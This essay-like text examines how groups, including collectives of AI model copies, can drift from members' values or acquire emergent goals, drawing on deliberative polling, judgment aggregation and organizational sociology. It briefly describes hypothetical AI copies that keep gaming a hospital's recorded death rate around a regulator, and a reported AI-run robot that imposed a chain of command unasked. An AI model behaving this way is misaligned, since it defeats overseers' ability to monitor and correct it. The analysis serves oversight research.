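The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* to find out what the public would think about an issue after considering it under good conditions. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the questionnaire again confidentially.

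*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a large American example, "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered nearly the same questionnaire but didn't attend. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of these, with at least 15 percent of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

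The table gives the average ratings for four of the 26.

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 7.93 → 5.32 | 3.26 → 2.44 | 4.67 → 2.88 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
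| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.49 → 2.96 | 8.08 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties came closer together on most of the 26 proposals, while the control group barely changed. But on immigration, Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved even further that way. On the Green New Deal, both parties became slightly less favorable and the gap did not narrow. The changes didn't all favor one party. On economic issues, participants moved to the right on average, and Democrats' support for some of the most ambitious redistribution plans fell by as much as 40 percentage points.

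One of the largest shifts seems to have happened because participants learned new facts. According to a column in Colorado Politics (2026), which draws on a book by Fishkin, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79 to 40 percent. Many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. During the discussions they learned that undocumented immigrants pay taxes, including sales and Social Security taxes, and have low crime rates. A Republican who cares about fairness to taxpayers can change his mind about the policy after learning this and still care just as much about taxpayers.

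In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people ten months later and found that their policy views had moved most of the way back, leaving no clear difference from the control group. Yet about a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and his co-authors attribute this gap to greater political engagement, but it also shows that balanced discussion can move people strongly in one direction on a question the organizers never asked them to decide.

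### Why some groups polarize and others don't

*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, found a pattern similar to that of America in One Room across 21 deliberative polls. It counted each group's discussion of each issue as one case, giving 2,601 cases. The groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4 percent of cases, slightly less often than chance would predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 towards the middle. Individuals changed their views by 0.203 on average, but not consistently in the direction their group already leaned.

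The Dallas and Colorado results are compatible because the groups worked under different conditions. The Colorado organizers put like-minded people together and asked them to reach a joint decision if they could. In a deliberative poll, random assignment brings in arguments that like-minded people might never hear, and the briefing materials and experts supply more. Moderators keep their own views to themselves and make sure the group discusses both sides. Participants give their final opinions in private, with no show of hands, which leaves less room for social comparison. Sunstein (2000) agreed that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributed this to the unusual setting.

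A deliberative poll includes all of these features at once, so it can't show which matter most. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports a more focused experiment that kept like-minded people together and changed only the rules. Researchers sorted participants by whether they viewed a linguistic minority favorably or unfavorably, then randomly assigned them to free discussion or to discussion with deliberative norms. Only the groups without these norms polarized. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015), people with anti-immigrant attitudes even became more tolerant after deliberating among themselves.

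This is useful for anyone designing a tree of Hughs, who are about as like-minded as a group can be. Random sampling can't make them more diverse, but a designer could require the copies to look for counterarguments and keep their verdicts private until the end.

Like-minded groups can also become more moderate without a moderator or balanced materials. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, gave people ten points each, worth half a euro apiece, to divide between themselves and a local refugee organization. People decided alone, then in groups of three after an anonymous online chat, then alone again. Selfish people in like-minded groups kept an average of 9.04 points at first, 7.19 in the group and 8.58 when alone again. Generous people in like-minded groups kept slightly more in the group than alone, but this change was too small to distinguish from chance.

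Perhaps the selfish participants all knew that an even split was the respectable choice and didn't want to argue openly for keeping nearly everything. Whatever the reason, they acted less selfishly as a group but were selfish again afterward, so the group's choice was a poor guide to what its members valued.

### Groups compete harder than individuals

Those groups were deciding how much to give to a charity. Groups tend to behave worse when they face another group, and psychologists have studied this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses to cooperate or defect. For example, each side might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each side earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

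In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in games of this kind. Groups were generally more competitive towards other groups than individuals were towards other individuals. Psychologists call this the *discontinuity effect* and usually explain it by greed and fear. A side may defect because it hopes to get 5 instead of 3, or because it fears getting nothing.

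Being in a group might strengthen both motives. Members can encourage one another to go for the higher payoff, and each can tell herself that she is doing it for her colleagues. She is also harder to blame personally. People also expect groups to be more aggressive than individuals, so each side has more reason to fear the other.

Wildschut and colleagues found that the effect was larger when members made one decision together rather than deciding separately, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was smaller when the opponent copied the other side's moves, so that a group couldn't keep exploiting it. That pattern fits an explanation based on greed, though people in these games usually played for small sums.

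In Dr. Lind's hospital, copies running the pharmacy and copies running admissions might fight over the budget more fiercely than two individual copies would. Each could truthfully say she was looking after patients. Her values would be unchanged, but she would be applying them to a narrower group of people. Hugh's tree would face the same risk if somebody divided it into teams with rival interests, but copies who each answer a separate question have nobody to compete with.

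### Moral dilemmas for groups of models

Language models also change their moral judgments in groups. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. A model either answered alone or discussed the dilemma for six rounds with one or two copies of itself, instructed to work towards a shared judgment. Agents rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7. After the discussion, each agent reflected privately and gave a final score.

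In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five, groups found the harm more acceptable than single agents did. The researchers call this a *utilitarian boost*, since utilitarians judge actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare. Discussion multiplied by about 1.8 the odds that an agent would rate the action above any given point on the scale. For example, if single agents rated the action above the midpoint 30 percent of the time, agents in groups would do so about 44 percent of the time. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly. In impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person to save several, discussion made no significant difference.

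All six models shifted in the same direction, Gemma 3 most strongly, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in triads. This isn't necessarily polarization, because polarization strengthens a group's initial leaning. Polarization should have made a group that leaned against pushing the man more opposed to doing so.

Groups of people show a similar boost. In one recent experiment that Keshmirian and colleagues discuss, people in groups became more sensitive to consequences without giving less weight to moral rules. It is less clear why groups of models shift. Keshmirian and colleagues report that, on average, these groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. But when each model's results are considered separately, none of the six became significantly more impartial, while five became significantly more willing to harm someone as a means to an end. Llama 3.3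 groups also became more favorable to some choices with the worst overall outcomes, which is hard to explain as better utilitarian reasoning.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the other agents cause the shift, because a group that talks for six rounds does much more thinking than an agent that answers once. The natural control would be a single agent that argues both sides with itself for just as long. If it made the same shift, the cause would be longer reflection, and we would have less reason to attribute the shift to the group.

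A group can acquire a preference its members lacked even when they give reasons for their choices. In one version of the word-matching game that Flint and colleagues used, agents could briefly justify their choices. Agents that started out neutral still came to favor one word, and did so more strongly in larger groups. The researchers have not yet established whether groups that exchange reasons can also reverse a preference.

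A less controlled comparison used a simulated plane crash on a desert island, where robots run by Claude Sonnet 4 had to keep ten human survivors alive. Nearly 70 percent of a lone robot's actions involved leading or coordinating, and it sometimes imposed a chain of command without asking anyone. Teams of three acted less decisively. They sometimes left hard choices to the survivors, such as who should get water first, and at other times presented control over people as help. However, there were only three runs of each kind, and the robot's instructions may have encouraged it to give orders. The experiment mainly shows that a single agent is not always safer than a team.

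### Has the group learned something or drifted?

A group can shift its views after discussion without losing its values. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, dispute the usual view that polarization is suspicious and moderation desirable. A group that moved from mild to firm opposition to slavery would have polarized, and few people would want to undo that change.

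Luskin and colleagues offer a better standard, which they call a person's *full-consideration attitude*: the opinion he would hold, given his own values and interests, if he had unlimited information and time to think. Suppose someone supports a policy at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would support it at 0.8 after full consideration. Discussion that moves him to 0.7 has helped him, although it has made him more extreme, while discussion that moves him to 0.5 has taken him further from his own values by making him more moderate.

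Nobody can directly observe the attitude a person would hold after full consideration. Luskin and colleagues infer from the lack of any regular pattern in their polls that people were mostly weighing the merits. Their inference is plausible, but it assumes that people's original opinions were about as likely to be too moderate as too extreme.

Checking whether a shift lasts doesn't help much in telling learning from drift. The selfish participants went back to keeping most of their points, which suggests that their values had never changed. But the voters in Dallas may have moved back because they forgot what they had learned, or because a year of campaigning exposed them to one-sided arguments again. A lasting change could also come from either learning or drift.

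A more informative test is to give a newcomer all the arguments without telling her who made them or how many people agreed. If she makes the same shift as the group, the arguments were enough to cause it. Otherwise, social pressure becomes a more likely explanation, though not the only one. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, and Fishkin and colleagues think people need discussion to weigh competing arguments properly.

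One could also give groups with opposite leanings the same balanced evidence. If they disagreed because each had heard only half the arguments, they should move closer together, as the two parties mostly did in Dallas. The groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs moved apart, but each supplied its own arguments. Some disagreement might survive any amount of evidence, because people can have different values.

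Copies remove that last complication, because they start with the same values. Someone could take the three copies of Dr. Lind whose support for earlier discharges rose to 86 percent, add a fresh copy who took no part in the discussion, and give all four the complete set of arguments on both sides, including the objections the three had missed. If all four then give the same answer, the original group had made a collective error because it lacked information. If the three still favor earlier discharges and the fresh copy doesn't, the discussion has changed how the three weigh the arguments, which would be good evidence of value drift.

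The same test would be easy to run on the models that discussed moral dilemmas, since researchers can start a fresh copy. It is much harder to run on people, who can't go back to how they were before an argument. But a fresh copy has the same weaknesses as the other copies, so an argument that misleads all of them will probably mislead the fresh copy too.

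## When a group can be said to have a goal that no member has

A fresh copy of Dr. Lind can show whether a discussion has changed how the others weigh the arguments, but she would be little help in finding a goal that only the group has. In the hospital that kept finding ways to lower its recorded death rate, she would agree with all her colleagues about what matters. It sounds odd to say that the hospital has the goal of a low recorded death rate when nobody in it does. Philosophers have approached this problem through a simpler puzzle about what a group believes.

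### Three votes and a contradiction

Suppose three copies of Dr. Lind sit on a panel that reviews experimental treatments. The hospital permits a treatment only if it is safe and the patient has consented. The copies have read different parts of the file, so they disagree.

| | Is it safe? | Did the patient consent? | Should we permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | Yes | No | No |
| Second copy | No | Yes | No |
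| Third copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy is consistent, but a majority holds that the treatment meets each condition, and a majority also holds that the hospital shouldn't permit it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. It is now called the *discursive dilemma* because the panel has to give something up. If it votes directly on whether to permit the treatment, it refuses but can't tell the patient which condition the treatment failed. If it votes on each condition and lets the decision follow, it approves a treatment that two of its three members would refuse.

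When a decision depends on three conditions, a group can commit to something that every member rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If the company votes on each condition separately and follows the results, it will buy the guard.

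The design of Hugh's tree makes it decide by premises, because only the top Hugh considers the conclusion. This favors approval whenever a plan has to meet several conditions. A majority that accepts the whole plan also accepts each condition, so a panel voting on premises approves every plan that a panel voting on conclusions would, and some others as well.

The tilt can be large. Suppose each copy independently has a 60 percent chance of judging any one condition met. With three copies and two conditions, a panel voting on premises approves 42 percent of plans, and a panel voting on conclusions approves 30 percent. With 101 copies, the figures are about 96 percent and well under 1 percent. If the conditions are in fact met and each copy has a 60 percent chance of noticing, voting on premises is better, by Condorcet's jury theorem. If the copies tend to say yes whether or not the conditions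 are met, a large panel voting on premises will approve nearly any plan. In both cases, no copy decided how permissive the panel should be.

### The impossibility theorem

A better voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgments can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are rational.
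- It counts members equally, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- It treats statements equally. The group's verdict on a statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- The group's views are themselves rational. The group accepts every statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows logically from what it accepts.

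The theorem holds for any group of two or more, as long as the agenda includes two separate statements, along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim.

The table above is nearly a proof for three members. Exactly two copies accept "it is safe", two accept "the patient consented", and two accept "it is not both". A rule that counts members equally and treats statements equally must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three, and either choice is a contradiction. The three statements can't all be true together, and rejecting "it is not both" means accepting that the treatment is both safe and consented to, when the rule has also rejected "it is safe". With an even number of members, a tie is enough to cause a contradiction, because the rule would have to treat a statement and its negation alike.

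Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem concerns preferences, such as voters' rankings of candidates. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit compared the two results and stressed that theirs concerns judgments, which can support or contradict one another. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), the usual theory of preferences can't explain the discursive dilemma, and other theorists soon replaced List and Pettit's theorem with stronger ones.

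Groups cope by giving up one of the conditions. Some give a chair the last word. Some vote only on premises, which treats the conclusion differently from other statements. A group can also require a large majority. With *k* statements, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees that the group never contradicts itself. For the hospital panel, this means more than two-thirds, so all three copies would have to agree, and the panel would have no view on safety, consent or permission.

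The mildest escape works when an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every statement, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. The majority's views are then exactly those of the member in the middle, so every view the group holds is held by at least one member. Copies that have read the same file might line up this way, but there is no particular reason to expect it of copies that each see a different fragment.

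### Group agents

The theorem is about beliefs and permissions, and a group can reach an unpopular verdict without pursuing any goal. List and Pettit argued further in a 2011 book that some organized groups are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says an agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that amount to goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to bring about its goals in light of its beliefs.

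List's main argument is that we can't explain how some groups behave without attributing goals to them. Economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, by assuming that they pursue goals based on their beliefs. If a property is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property, much as physicists have grounds for believing in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers only some groups. Workers on strike act together, but their individual aims explain the strike well enough, and treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent explains nothing.

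The discursive dilemma shows that a group's attitudes need not reduce to its members' attitudes, even though the members determine them. List argues that the members don't determine them issue by issue. To know whether the panel will permit the treatment, you need to know every copy's view on every condition and the panel's procedure. In extreme cases, such as the electrocution guard, the group holds an attitude that no member shares.

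List then suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI whose hardware is social, whereas a robot's is electronic and an animal's is biological. He also notes that people make up a group, but usually only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on. An amplified system blurs this distinction because it runs on computers but its parts are imitations of people.

List's paper is mostly about responsibility. He holds that a moral agent must meet a more demanding standard than an agent. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers have built them to meet that standard or someone has agreed to take on the liability. On his account, a group of decent people could be an agent and still lack the capacity for moral reasoning that each of them has, so the group may not inherit their values.

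### The case that group goals are shorthand

Many philosophers think that talk of group goals is only a convenient way of talking about people. In Botting's example, "The Simpsons went to church" can mean that Homer, Marge, Bart and Lisa each went, without implying that the family has a mind of its own. Harder cases need a longer paraphrase that mentions rules as well as people. "The company wants to enter the Chinese market" might mean that the directors voted for it, that managers will earn bonuses if it happens, and that staff who stall expect trouble.

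Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, attacks the argument from the discursive dilemma. The dilemma arises only if members vote sincerely, and he thinks they often won't. Suppose the first copy on the hospital panel cares most about stopping the treatment, and she knows how the others will vote and that the panel decides by premises. She believes the treatment is safe but votes that it isn't, and the panel refuses it. If the second copy believes there was consent but likewise votes that there wasn't, the minutes will record that the treatment was neither safe nor consented to, although two of the three copies believe it was safe and two believe it was consented to.

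Members who care more about the premises can misreport their view of the conclusion instead. In Moen's main example, a committee is deciding whether to give an academic tenure, and the members' priorities determine the result under each of three procedures. An observer could understand the committee by looking at what each member was trying to achieve, but not by treating it as a single mind that forms its own opinions.

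*An impossibility result on methodological individualism* (Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte, 2021) proves that a well-established logic for describing what individual agents do and ought to do can't express the statement that a group of two or more performs a permissible group action. This rules out one exact kind of paraphrase, but not looser explanations in terms of people and rules, which are all that most defenders of the shorthand view need.

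I think Moen is right about many real committees, but his argument implies a problem for amplification. Strategic voting requires members who know how the others will vote and care enough about the outcome to misreport their views. Designers of a tree want honest copies, and the copies at the bottom don't know what question the tree is answering. Under these conditions, members can't pull the group back towards what they want.

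The two sides also agree more than they seem to. List and Pettit don't believe in any mysterious force beyond people organized in a certain way, and nobody on the other side denies that people following rules can produce results none of them wanted. For someone overseeing a powerful collective, whether it has a mind matters less than whether it will keep moving toward the same outcome when someone tries to stop it.

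### A test for an emergent goal

An observer can check for a group goal without settling the philosophical questions. A group has a goal, in the sense that matters here, if it moves towards some end from varied starting points, compensates for obstacles, and would still do both if other people replaced its members. Such a goal is emergent if the members didn't choose it.

The clearest sign of a goal is a series of different methods that share only the end they serve. A river reaches the sea from many starting points, flows around boulders, and carries on although its water is always new. But its water only runs downhill, so a high enough ridge turns it into a lake. A person trying to reach the sea would climb the ridge, moving away from the sea for a while, or take a train. Dr. Lind's hospital changed its method each time the regulator blocked one, and the methods had only their effect on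 the recorded death rate in common.

Replacing the members rules out the explanation that one determined member is behind the behavior. The test works best if the newcomers have ordinary values and haven't heard about the suspected goal from the people they replace. If the behavior resumes, the observer has reason to suspect whatever was left in place. For example, if fresh copies of Dr. Lind inherit the same targets and reporting forms and the dodging resumes, the targets and forms may be the cause.

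In a stock market crash, investors have bought shares with borrowed money, and when prices dip, their lenders demand repayment. The investors sell, prices fall further, and more lenders demand repayment. Nobody wants this except a few people who have bet on a fall. The crash passes the replacement part of the test, since any other investors with the same debts would have to sell too. But the same investors with little debt would have kept their shares through the dip, and if the exchange suspends trading and buyers come back, nobody looks for another way to push prices down. The crash therefore comes from a weakness in the market rather than a goal. An organization can also do great harm through a weakness such as sloppiness, which neither it nor its members pursue as a goal. List discusses a British ferry company whose ship sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, after what an inquiry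 described as sloppiness from top to bottom.

The review panel is a closer call. Its permissive tilt appears across many different cases and would survive a complete change of members, because it comes from the practice of voting on premises. But the tilt is a bias rather than a goal, because it disappears at once if the hospital tells the panel to vote on conclusions, and the panel doesn't start approving treatments by some other route. A panel that took majority votes on everything and issued contradictory rulings would be even further from having a goal, since its rulings would serve no single end. Moen reports that List and Pettit credit group agents with a desire for consistency, and a panel that kept repairing its contradictions by whatever means it could find would come closer to passing the test, though its members would probably endorse that end.

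A firm may replace every employee several times and still make money. When a competitor undercuts its main product, it develops another, and when a government bans that one, it moves into services. List remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit economists' model of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. Such a firm passes all three parts of the test, even though many of its staff may not care about profit and work there for the salary or the company of their colleagues. The shorthand view also accepts that the firm has this goal, and can explain the firm's behavior because pay and promotion give each newcomer a reason to do what the last person did.

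The goal may not be *emergent*, since the founders wanted profits, the shareholders still do, and the staff knew about it when they joined. A clearer case would be a firm that kept finding ways to survive when its owners and staff would all have preferred to close it and share out the money. There are some candidates in the history of organizations.

The test can miss a goal. A weak group may have a goal but fail at the first obstacle, and a competent group may meet so few obstacles that an observer learns little. Someone also has to guess the goal before trying to block it, which is easy when the goal involves a recorded death rate and much harder when it involves something nobody has thought to measure.

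### Do groups become more single-minded as they become more capable?

A collective whose behavior is incoherent won't pass the test for having any goal, good or bad. Capable collectives are therefore more worrying if capability tends to make them single-minded. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey on this. He asked four people to list machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, for a total of 60 entries. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one fixed set of goals explains an entity's behavior and how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The raters didn't know his hypothesis.

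Within every category, including organizations, the entries that one set of raters considered more intelligent were the ones the other set considered less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superintelligent machine single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal was less likely than many people feared. But he also thought organizations might be an exception to this pattern, because their internal rules could direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of them could manage alone. The rankings couldn't settle this, because the raters had no agreed way of comparing a company with a person. At least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual, simply because organizations are made of people.

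*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes its survey as a pilot, which is fair because it had only 14 participants, all of whom knew the author and had or were studying for a doctorate. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. A clever organization may also look incoherent because outsiders can't follow its plans. One commenter on the post objected that its notion of coherence overrates the coherence of anything with simple reflexes, such as a thermostat.

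An organization can become less coherent and still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that what an entity achieves depends roughly on its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies consistently. If a company's ability triples while the share falls from 60 to 40 percent, it pursues its goal twice as effectively as before. The survey also compared different organizations at one moment, so it can't show what happens to one organization as it adds members or gains ability, and it didn't cover whose goals the coherent organizations were pursuing.

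Sohl-Dickstein later helped measure incoherence in language models rather than rely on opinions about it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked language models each question many times. They split the models' error into the squared error of the average answer (squared *bias*) and the scatter around that average (*variance*), much as one can split the error of the Zurich students' estimates. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones.

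Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The most important result for collectives was that averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged. For example, if a single copy has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, variance makes up 90 percent of its error. Pooling the answers of 90 copies would cut the variance to 0.1 and the total error from 10 to 1.1, of which variance would make up only 9 percent. The group would be wrong far less than its members, and its remaining errors would nearly all be of the same kind.

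So when members' answers can be averaged, pooling them can make a group more coherent than its members, whatever happens to individual minds as they grow more capable. But Hägele and colleagues noted that an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again, and in that case the scatter in its actions may build up.

But a group can make the same error consistently without having a goal. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that by this definition a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. To tell consistent error from a goal, an examiner could remove the wrong option that the pooled copies keep choosing. If their next choices follow no pattern, they shared a blind spot. If, across many questions, they keep choosing whichever remaining option serves the same end, there is reason to suspect a goal.

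## How organizations come to pursue ends their members did not choose

Researchers can test a language model for an emergent goal by removing one of its options and asking again. They can't do this to a political party or a bank, but organizations last for decades, replace most of their members and run into real obstacles, so their histories contain rough versions of the test. Sociologists and economists have used those histories for more than a century to explain how people can end up working for goals they never chose.

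### Leaders nobody can replace

In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the German sociologist Robert Michels asked why a few officials had come to control the socialist parties of his day, even though those parties promised democracy. He attributed this more to workload than to ambition.

Thousands of members can't meet for every decision, so they choose delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. Some early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and every member had to sign an authorization before the chief could negotiate wages. As the work grows, it requires technical knowledge and skill at public speaking, and the delegates become salaried professionals. The members now get summary reports, much like the top Hugh in his tree, and can't easily judge or replace the people who write them.

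A leader in that position can win arguments by offering to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy's parliament resigned after disagreeing with party members about a general strike. All but three won their seats back.

The leaders also come to need the party, because it pays them. Drochon writes in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* that Michels thought the leaders meant well but came to care more about the party's survival than about its goals. Michels used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties didn't oppose the First World War. They depended on their national states, and resisting the war would have put the parties at risk.

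Max Weber, Michels's mentor, sent him objections after reading an advance copy, and Drochon develops one of them. Michels believed that cautious leaders had betrayed a revolutionary rank and file, but the members seem to have wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, and the leaders' caution suited them. Michels also treated any separation between leaders and followers as a defeat for democracy. But a party can be an oligarchy in his sense and still serve ends its members endorse, although they will find it harder to notice and object if it stops doing so.

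### Rules that become sacred

Ordinary officials can lose sight of an organization's purpose even when they have little to gain. Merton (1957) explained how in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A large office works only if its staff are reliable, so it encourages them to feel strongly about following rules. To be safe, it encourages more of this feeling than the work requires, as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load. Officials then come to care about the rules instead of the purpose the rules serve. When a case comes up that nobody foresaw when writing a rule, the official applies the rule anyway, and the office fails in that case because of a habit that generally makes it efficient.

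Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau turned him down because he had left the country, even though he had left on a ship flying the American flag as part of an American expedition to Antarctica.

The bureau's decision may be less absurd than it looks. Its officials explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would mean taking sides on an international question, which was not their job. Some rules seem pointless to a client because he can't see what other purposes they serve.

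Self-interest is part of the cause, since promotion by seniority rewards people for staying out of trouble. Merton suspected that pride mattered more. Officials identify with their way of doing things and resist changes that outsiders impose. He noted that even pickpockets enjoy mastering a difficult pocket. This shift from ends to means, which sociologists call *goal displacement*, is a form of value drift. Dr. Lind's copies had no careers to protect, but the discharge handbook in her hospital drifted in much the same way.

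### Allies and bargains

Organizations also take on ends from outside. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Its leaders believed in working through local institutions, and they needed local allies to protect the agency from hostile politicians and power companies. Sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the agency took on some of its allies' ends as a result.

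The agency handed its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an association of better-off farmers. The colleges brought their own priorities, and soon people inside the agency were opposing other federal programs that helped poor tenant farmers. The agency also gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. In return, its allies defended it in Washington, and the electricity program survived. Selznick called this *co-optation*: an organization takes outsiders into its leadership to ward off a threat and then has to accommodate their aims.

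In Selznick's account, nobody at the top set out to favor prosperous farmers. A later history, SUNY Press' *Power Plays*, re-examines his work and gives political conflict and "ruthless domination" a much larger role. If that is right, some people chose the new ends, fought for them, and won.

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that individuals have goals and "collectivities of people do not". Gibbons treats this as one of their central ideas in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019). On their view, a firm is a coalition of people who want different things, and what we call its goals are the terms of their bargain. Members often bargain with promises about policy, because a manager can't write an enforceable contract for every future decision. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean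 who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor fields such as strategy over others such as finance.

Such a promise can outlive the bargain. Cyert and March thought that precedents and budgets preserve an organization's past bargains. Suppose the dean and the professors who supported her retire. By then the school has hired a dozen strategists, who vote to hire more. A new professor might struggle to find anyone who had ever decided that the school should be devoted to strategy. An ordinary trade would have given the school an end that its current members didn't choose.

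It also began with a disagreement. Gibbons contrasts March's approach with *team theory*, in which members share all their interests and are limited only by time and information. Whether such failures require conflicting interests matters a good deal for a tree of copies.

### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

Organizations sometimes pursue ends their members did not choose because people do what their employer pays them to do. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, gives several examples, including an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Because customers complained when the company paid them too little but not when it paid too much, new employees soon learned the saying "When in doubt, pay it out!"

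The pay scheme made matters worse. Outstanding workers got a 5 percent raise, above-average workers got 4 percent, and grossly negligent workers got 3 percent. Nearly everyone was rated above average, but anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. Most workers could therefore gain only one percentage point by doing excellent work but could lose four through poor attendance, and the company got good attendance.

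Kerr also described how Broward County, Florida, paid for hearings on whether elderly or disabled people could manage their own affairs. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapable and $125 for finding the person capable. In 1993, 570 of the 598 completed cases, or 95 percent, ended in a finding of incapacity. Families may bring such cases mainly when the incapacity is obvious, so we can't tell from the figure alone how many findings the fees changed.

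Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organizations often need to serve two contradictory goals, and that a mismatch between what they reward and what they say they want can be sensible. For example, a police department may have to do a lot of social work, whatever its official aims. If Boettger and Greer are right, outsiders may misjudge an organization's goals whether they infer them from its pay scheme or its mission statement.

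Kerr's examples can be explained without assuming that the group has a goal of its own. Each claims clerk wanted an easy day and a raise, and this led to the overpayments. Kerr granted that some people do good work whatever the rewards, but said their employer is then only "a fortunate bystander".

### The foundation that beat polio

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By the mid-1950s it had more than 3,100 county chapters and a large number of volunteers. It also had a working vaccine, so it could have declared its goal met and closed.

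In *Defining preventable birth defects*, Dron (2025) used the foundation's archives to trace what it did instead. In 1953 its president, Basil O'Connor, asked an aide, Melvin Glasser, to think about the foundation's future. Donations began to fall the next year, before the final results of the vaccine trial. The staff considered causes including arthritis, the common cold, dental health, old age and juvenile delinquency. In April 1955 O'Connor told reporters that the foundation might turn to mental health, as the health campaigner Mary Lasker had urged, according to an oral history with her at Columbia University. Lasker never learned why he decided otherwise. In July 1958 the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and juvenile arthritis while continuing its work on polio.

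The foundation considered causes as unrelated as dental health and juvenile delinquency, but any new cause had to keep the volunteers interested and attract small gifts from people of every class and region. It paid for surveys of the public and interviews with its volunteers to find out what would work. The researchers advised it to offer hope of a scientific solution. Glasser had already written to O'Connor in 1954 that contributions often rested on "fantasy hope", and that even a slight promise of an eventual cure would be enough.

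The staff saw a strong argument against choosing birth defects. Medicine couldn't yet help most of the affected children, including many of the most severely disabled, so the foundation would have to refuse them care. This dismayed the staff, but the foundation chose birth defects anyway.

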